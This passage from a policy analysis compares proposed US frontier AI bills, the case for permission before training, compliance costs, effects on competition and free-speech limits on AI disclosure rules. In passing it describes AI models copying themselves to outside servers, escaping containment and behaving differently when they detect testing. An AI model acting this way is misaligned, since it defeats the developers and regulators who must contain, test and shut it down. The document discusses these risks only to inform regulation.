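This part of the bill has changed most since July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, reports that neither Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act nor its two main rivals would preempt stronger state laws. If one of them passed in that form, federal law would set a minimum and states could require more. The revision still sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, whose support might depend on restoring some preemption.

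### The rival bills in Congress

One of those rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing a model. The regulator would rely on independent verification organisations for the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

They consider the other rival, the SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published it as a discussion draft, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they are used internally or released. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

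The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the federal testing centre, limit how fast a company's models may gain capabilities or how many resources the company may put into developing them. CAISI could presumably use the second power to limit a training run's compute before the run started. This makes the SAFE AI Act the closest of the three to requiring permission before training, although it does not require every developer to ask for it.

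The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to give the Energy Department a model's data, weights, architecture and other details for an evaluation programme before deploying it. Within 360 days, the department would recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. Until then, the bill would mainly block releases by companies that refused to disclose this information, because it sets no safety standard that a model must meet.

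*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, supports the bill but argues that disclosure should begin before training and internal use, because a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone outside the company had access to it. The incidents of 2026 have made the argument about internal use much stronger. An expert quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* also wanted incident reporting, because tests before deployment cannot find every risk. The bill appears not to have advanced.

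Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar began negotiating another bill in 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The Commerce Secretary could also ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

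The Senate plan would have overridden state laws too. In September, organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen objected in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluations and protection for stronger state laws. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators also disagreed about how far to go. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The senators appear not to have published a text.

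Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. His office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a pause on all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would also enforce a ban on superintelligence.

| Proposal | What stops a model | Who decides | How long it lasts | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
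| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Introduced; Trahan has revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval for release | New Commerce Department regulator | Until approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet safety standards, or an emergency order | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Until the model meets the standards, for ordinary cases | Discussion draft |
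| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Failure to disclose before deployment | Energy Department | Until the developer discloses | No apparent progress |
| Senate draft | A finding that the model is unsafe to release | Federal government | Not settled | Talks stalled in September |
| Sanders bill | Advanced development without federal rules in place | Congress at first, then a new agency | Until the agency has rules and reviews | Released in September |

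The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed appeals process, and the Senate negotiators also planned a route to federal court. Courts can normally review a federal agency's final decision even when the law does not mention appeals. Whether a company may proceed during the appeal matters more to it. Under a gate it usually may not, so a long delay could harm the company as much as losing the appeal.

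Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce it again. Hashim and colleagues say Democrats will control the new Congress.

### What companies and campaigners have proposed

OpenAI has changed its position several times. It called for licensing in 2023, but in June 2026 Altman asked Congress to give the government the capacity to test models, not the authority to block them, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. OpenAI's plan that month would have made a federal evaluation compulsory before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator could not have stopped the release, and that a developer could have gone ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

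By September OpenAI was asking for more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI also wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour. It supported common standards for when development should slow or stop, but Lehane did not address the main question about any power to halt a model, which is who should be able to enforce those standards against a company that disagreed.

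Anthropic proposed aviation-style testing in June and followed it with a draft bill in October. Aviation is a useful comparison because it requires approval at more than one stage. A regulator must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, but even a prototype needs permission before its first test flight. The regulator bases that permission on whether the flight can be done safely, without requiring proof that the finished aircraft will be safe. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to check containment and shutdown before a model starts to act on computer systems, then review the model more fully before release.

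On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal that is not yet a bill in Congress. It would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy AI systems that could cause serious harm, and it would ban the most dangerous systems. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it would address the gap in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill that lets companies use untested models internally.

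### Should a developer need permission to train?

The best reason to require approval before training is that some harms cannot be undone. If someone steals a model's weights, or the model copies itself to computers outside the company, no order can bring every copy back. A stop order may also come too late. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop its own run on 20 September, and a Commerce Secretary would need at least that long to learn what had happened.

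Money is another reason to decide early. At the same price of $2 an hour, the chips for Larkspur's 104-day run would cost about $500 million. If a regulator refused permission on the first day, the company could still use them for something else. Refusing release on day 105 would block a finished model that customers and investors were waiting for. The money already spent should not, in theory, affect the decision, but the finished model could earn billions, so the company would fight harder and the regulator would need stronger evidence to resist.

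But the regulator would have to rely on a forecast, and forecasts of dangerous abilities are inaccurate. Suppose that 5 of every 100 planned runs would produce an unacceptably dangerous model, and that an assessment before training flags four of them but also flags about 19 of the 95 safe runs. If the regulator refuses permission for every flagged run, it will stop 23 runs, 19 of them by mistake, and still allow one dangerous run. If tests on the trained model catch the same four but flag only five safe ones, waiting for those tests would prevent 14 mistakes. These numbers are invented, but when few runs are dangerous, even a fairly good forecast produces mostly false alarms.

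False alarms can still be worth accepting if a delay costs much less than the harm it might prevent. A 30-day delay would cost Larkspur $144 million in idle chips. That is worth paying to prevent a $1 billion disaster if the chance of the disaster is above about 14 percent, or a $100 billion disaster if the chance is above about 0.14 percent. These thresholds leave out the benefits people lose while they wait, and assume that the delay removes the danger completely. Nobody can reliably estimate a probability as small as 0.14 percent before training, so the decision would depend heavily on how bad the regulator thought the worst case could be.

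An agency with too few staff will also make mistakes. It will let dangerous models through if developers may proceed whenever it misses a deadline, as under OpenAI's June plan, and it will stop safe projects if a missed deadline counts as a refusal. Congress would have to fund enough expert staff before either rule could work well, and the European Commission's team of 36 shows how hard it can be to build such a team.

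An approval requirement would also need to define a training run clearly. OpenAI's models pass through many separate training and testing jobs, and a company could start one below the compute threshold and extend it later. Requiring approval for every job would slow harmless research, but a rule covering only the largest jobs would miss capable models that need less compute.

Better staffing would do less to prevent political abuse. An official who can refuse permission to train can favour a friendly company, punish a critic or demand changes that have nothing to do with safety. The Fable 5 order shows how quickly a government can take a model away from the public without clear rules, though it does not prove that such abuse happened. A gate also lets an official do harm less visibly, by leaving an application unanswered. Under Section 8, by contrast, the Secretary would at least have to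 issue an order and tell Congress within three days.

Section 8 still gives a great deal of power to one political appointee, the Secretary, who would have to consult the department's head of AI security but could overrule that person. An independent commission could be safer, especially if it had to publish its reasons and meet firm deadlines. Free-speech law may also limit the government's power.

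The case for early control is strongest for requirements that a regulator can check without predicting what the model will do. Before pretraining, inspectors can test whether the network is isolated, the weights are protected and the shutdown mechanism works. A developer that failed would have to fix the fault before training, and a mistaken objection would usually delay the model by days or weeks rather than prevent it from being built. Before reinforcement learning or any use with tools, the regulator could examine results from the model itself and require stronger safeguards if it had crossed a threshold.

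Requiring full permission to train every frontier model is harder to justify. Belfield would reserve this requirement for particular runs at a later stage, when models are more dangerous and regulators have more experience. It would make sense if a developer already had strong evidence that a run was extremely dangerous, for example because a smaller model trained the same way had repeatedly escaped containment.

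None of the main bills combines these checks this way, though the SAFE AI Act contains most of the powers needed. Its timetable is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

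## What are the main objections to making these duties law?

Opponents raise similar objections to all the bills before Congress, and to milder duties, even though the bills would give the government very different amounts of control. They argue that the duties would cost too much, help competitors, and create paperwork without making companies safer. In the United States, they also argue that some of the duties would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

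### What would compliance cost?

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is one of the few detailed estimates of compliance costs, and it covers the strictest version of the EU's rules then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, The Future Society estimated that a developer would spend about €640,000 on extra internal tests, €410,000 on outside evaluation, and €360,000 on documents and quality management. The total of €1.4 million was 0.07 percent of the €2 billion cost of building the model. For a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, the share was 1.34 percent.

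The EU never enacted that version, and The Future Society used the estimate to argue for stricter rules. The estimate also left out the red-teaming that companies already did. The 2023 allowance for outside evaluation would pay for only the most basic audit, based on later figures from Brundage and colleagues.

Critics' figures are not much higher. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read an early version of the RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Such estimates are weak evidence, and these vary widely. But even the highest first-year estimate, at a generous $400 an hour, comes to only about $1.1 million.

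The Commerce Department estimated that the reporting rule it proposed in 2024 would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called this far too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). If the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need about two full-time employees.

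Training a frontier model costs far more than auditing one. Epoch AI's *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016, and expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Even these figures leave out most of the spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only a tenth of it on final runs. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training models in 2025, so a $5 million audit would have added about 0.1 percent to that cost.

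The larger costs come from safeguards and waiting. The table compares them for Larkspur, using the same chip prices as before. The monitoring figure applies OpenAI's estimate of 20 percent extra computing to Larkspur's 35 days of reinforcement learning.

| Item | Cost | Equivalent time on Larkspur's chips |
|---|---|---|
| First-year paperwork, highest estimate for the early RAISE Act | $1.1 million | 6 hours |
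| Continuous outside audit for a year | About $5 million | 1 day |
| Monitoring during reinforcement learning | $34 million | 7 days |
| Pausing for all six rounds of tests | $144 million | 30 days |

Cost is therefore a weak objection to requiring developers to write and publish reports, but a serious objection to requiring them to wait. Running early tests alongside training would reduce the cost of waiting.

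Fixed costs would burden smaller companies more. Brundage concluded in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could meet most of the draft's heaviest requirements. Start-ups might not be able to. California's revenue test already spares small developers most of the work, and if lawmakers lowered the compute threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models, they would have good reason to keep that test.

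Taxpayers would pay relatively little. A California Legislature analysis estimated that SB 53 would cost the state's justice department $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. But eight people would struggle to investigate several of the world's richest companies at once.

### Would the rules help competitors?

A developer that spends a month on safety tests may fall behind a competitor that skips them. Industry groups add that poorly targeted rules would cause this delay for little benefit. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that using the cost of compute to identify risky models could catch harmless ones and miss dangerous smaller ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold,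 which supports the concern about missing dangerous smaller models.

Critics also object to rules that prescribe particular tests, because the tests go out of date. Vague rules have drawn complaints too. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's governor wrote that the original RAISE Act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". A reporting standard that applies to any test would address both complaints.

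How much a developer would lose to its competitors depends mostly on how long it has to wait. A week's work on a report that staff can write during training would hardly help a rival in China, but a three-month licensing review might. No one has measured either effect well, partly because no country has required such a review for frontier models.

In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the UK's business secretary, opposed a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he was concerned Britain could lose access to the models if it imposed this duty. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*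 (2026), Reynolds pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China.

The British government wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, and plans to seek one while it holds the G20 presidency in 2027 (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government also proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A power to test some models is milder than a duty to test every model before release, but a company that would leave Britain over the duty might dislike the power too.

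In November, a committee of MPs had reached the opposite conclusion from Reynolds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any legal right to access models or power to stop their release. Its chair, Liam Byrne, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

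Companies do sometimes withhold products. In 2024 Meta kept its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, although the dispute was mainly about data protection. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have continued to sell in the EU since the AI Act's duties took effect, and the Code of Practice they signed usually requires outside evaluators.

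The EU is a much larger market than Britain, so Reynolds may be right that Britain has less bargaining power. His argument is strongest against a test that developers would have to run only for Britain. If Britain accepted tests done for the EU or the United States, a company would have little reason to leave. The argument also does not apply to the United States, where most of these developers are based.

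### Would companies produce paper instead of safety?

*New York's RAISE Act* (2026), by the law firm Burgher Gray, predicts "compliance theater", in which developers keep records of tests that reveal little about real catastrophes. The main reason it gives is that laboratory tests cannot reproduce what happens when millions of people use a model. AI reporting laws are too new to show whether the prediction is right, but drug companies and the US government have worked under similar duties for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

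#### Clinical trials

Since 2007, US law has required sponsors of most drug and medical device trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must state the main outcome researchers will measure and how many people they plan to enrol. They must normally post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The government can fine sponsors who fail to post results more than $10,000 a day.

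Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 clinical trials with results due and reported in *The Lancet* that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41 percent, late for 23 percent and not at all for 36 percent. Drug companies did better than universities and hospitals.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law requiring sponsors to post clinical trial results. The government had not fined anyone by then. Even preliminary warning letters helped, though. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) found that most sponsors who received one then posted their results.

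Despite poor compliance, the rules seem to have changed what the public learns. Constance Zou and colleagues (2018) studied trials that supported the approval of drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Before the 2007 law, successful trials were about 1.5 times as likely to appear in a journal as unsuccessful ones, but this difference disappeared among trials covered by the law.

Registration may also have made it harder to present a failed trial as a success, because researchers who must name their main outcome in advance cannot easily switch to a more favorable one later. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration began, 57 percent reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 8 percent of the 25 published afterwards. Registration probably doesn't explain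 the whole drop, because other things changed around 2000 and newer treatments had to improve on better existing care.

Some researchers still switch outcomes. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Readers can detect such changes only when the original plans are available.

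The comparison with AI is close in one important respect, because Larkspur could run ten biology tests and publish only the lowest score, just as a drug company could once run several trials and publish only the best one. If Larkspur had to register each test, its threshold and the number of tasks before starting, a missing result would be obvious. The capability forecasts in a pre-training assessment could be registered in advance too.

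The comparison with drug trials fails in other respects. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do. Researchers can also compare thousands of drug trials, while only a few companies release frontier models. And drug makers must convince the FDA to approve a drug before they can sell it, as well as file results. The evidence on trials shows that compulsory reporting can give the public more honest information, but it does not show that reporting alone would prevent a disaster.

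#### Environmental impact statements

An environmental impact statement, like a pre-training assessment, is done in advance. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a US federal agency must write one before it builds, funds or permits a project that would significantly affect the environment. The agency predicts the effects, compares alternatives and answers public comments.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality (2020) found that environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took a median of 3.5 years and an average of 4.5. The average final statement was more than 600 pages long. In 2023 Congress set a normal limit of two years and 150 pages, not counting appendices. Even two years is about seven times as long as Larkspur's training run.

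Lawsuits add further delay. The Breakthrough Institute (2024), which favours faster permits, studied appeals decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them, but cases ended on average 4.2 years after the agency published its review. An agency that expects a lawsuit has reason to write a longer document, whether or not the extra pages improve the project.

There is less evidence of benefit. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office found that agencies had little information on the costs or benefits of these reviews. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions, so an agency can describe serious damage and then go ahead. The process does sometimes change a decision. Energy Secretary James Watkins told Congress in 1992 that it had kept the government from rushing into the wrong technology for making tritium, which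 is used in nuclear weapons.

Impact forecasts have a mixed record. Ralf Buckley (1991) compared predictions in Australian impact statements with actual outcomes and found that the predictions precise enough to test were 44 percent accurate on average. They were less accurate when the damage was worse than expected. This is a concern for pre-training assessments because underestimating a danger is a more serious mistake than overestimating it.

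A frontier developer can compare a forecast with a checkpoint within weeks and stop training while the model is still incomplete. A dam builder lacks this advantage, because a dam's full effect on a river may take decades to appear, and by then the dam is hard to remove. However, rivers change slowly enough for a two-year study to remain useful, while a study that long of a planned AI model would be obsolete before it was finished.

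The environmental record supports requiring a short assessment that the developer must update and compare with results. It also supports limiting who can sue, as SB 53 already does by allowing only the attorney general to seek penalties.

### How free speech limits the government

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to force someone to say something (compelled speech) and to block speech before it happens (prior restraint). Compelled speech is the main problem for duties to publish, and prior restraint is the main problem for approval rules.

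Courts review some kinds of compelled speech more strictly than others. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to make businesses disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. If the government makes a company express an opinion on a contested subject, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government usually fails this test, which requires it to show a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim.

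#### Reports about harm to children

The closest precedent for an AI risk assessment is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in August 2024. A California law required online businesses to write a report before offering a new service that children were likely to use. The businesses had to judge whether the service's design could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. The attorney general could ask for the report but had to keep it confidential.

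The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions about which content might harm children and pushed them to remove lawful content that the state disliked. Requiring companies to write these opinions for the government was compelled speech even if the opinions stayed confidential. The state also had less restrictive options, such as offering companies incentives or educating parents and children.

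The judges suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. They objected to this law because it concerned the risk of children seeing disfavoured speech.

Most catastrophic risks are easier to separate from speech. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers or copies itself to another company's servers is taking an action. Biological risk is harder to classify because a model helps an attacker by producing text. A developer could argue that requiring it to judge whether that text gives "expert-level" help forces it to give an opinion about content. The state would answer that it wants to prevent mass deaths, which is about as compelling a reason as a government can have. It would still have to show that a narrower rule, such as a duty to report test scores, would not be enough.

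#### Reports about content moderation

Three weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked part of another California law. That part required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and on what they did about posts in each one. The state would publish the reports. The court concluded that the requirement probably forced companies to reveal their opinions on contested political questions. In February 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

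A frontier developer could cite this decision to challenge a duty to publish its view of which risks are acceptable. The decision would help less against a duty to publish test results, because whether Larkspur's model solved 12 of 60 tasks is a matter of fact, while people disagree about what counts as hate speech.

The Ninth Circuit made a similar division in a November 2026 ruling on climate reports. It let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. It temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers, and financial risks from climate change. A company can measure its own fuel use much more directly than it can predict its future losses, and an AI developer can likewise measure a model's test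 scores much more directly than it can predict the chance of a catastrophe.

#### xAI's challenge

xAI's lawsuit against California's AB 2013 is the pending case that could most affect AI disclosure. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains that xAI relies on the First Amendment and on constitutional protections for property and due process. The company argues that the law is too vague and would "eviscerate" its trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

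On 4 March a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law while the case continues (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* cautions that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional, because the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)).

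California says its AI disclosure law serves an important public interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which normally defends free speech against the government, supports the state on this question. The institute argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, a statement on its brief, that governments should have substantial freedom to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

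The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). If xAI wins on free-speech grounds, developers could challenge even requirements to report simple facts about their models. A win on trade-secret grounds would threaten SB 53 much less, because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets.

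#### Why the form of the duty matters

Of these duties, reporting facts to a regulator carries the least legal risk. Companies already report accidents, emissions and workplace injuries, and courts rarely treat such reports as a free-speech problem. Planned compute, test scores, security incidents and the number of abandoned tests are similar kinds of facts. Requiring companies to publish them carries somewhat more risk, mainly because competitors could read them, but the government still has the stronger case under *Zauderer* if the facts are uncontroversial.

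A duty to publish an opinion about risk is more vulnerable to legal challenge. If a law made Larkspur declare that its model posed an "unreasonable" danger, the company could object that the state was forcing it to condemn its own product. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because it makes developers summarise assessments under frameworks they write themselves. A law could reduce the legal risk further by requiring developers to disclose the score, the threshold and the decision, which are facts about what the company did. US securities rules already require some opinions of this kind, since public companies must describe the main risks to their business to investors.

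A ban on training raises a different question, because training is mainly something a company does with computers. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, which are machine instructions that no person can read, but probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI. Opponents of a ban would reply that the purpose of training a language model is to produce speech.

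The law on this point is unsettled. *Bernstein v. Department of State* concerned export rules that required a mathematician to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel protected the version that people could read, but did not extend its ruling to the version only machines use. Mark and Scher consider model weights more like the machine version. The panel's decision is not binding, and no court has applied its reasoning to a frontier model.

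Even if courts treated a model as speech, an approval rule could survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system but allowed such systems if the censor must decide quickly, a court can promptly review the decision, and the government has to prove its case. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an order could stop a model for up to 45 days before ordinary judicial review, which a court following *Freedman* might find too long.

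Banning the publication of AI research would be much harder to defend because it would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government failed to meet a similar standard in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did temporarily stop a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

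Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a bigger legal obstacle to an approval rule than free speech. Congress would have to give an agency clear authority, and the agency would have to follow procedures so slow that its rules might be out of date by the time they took effect.
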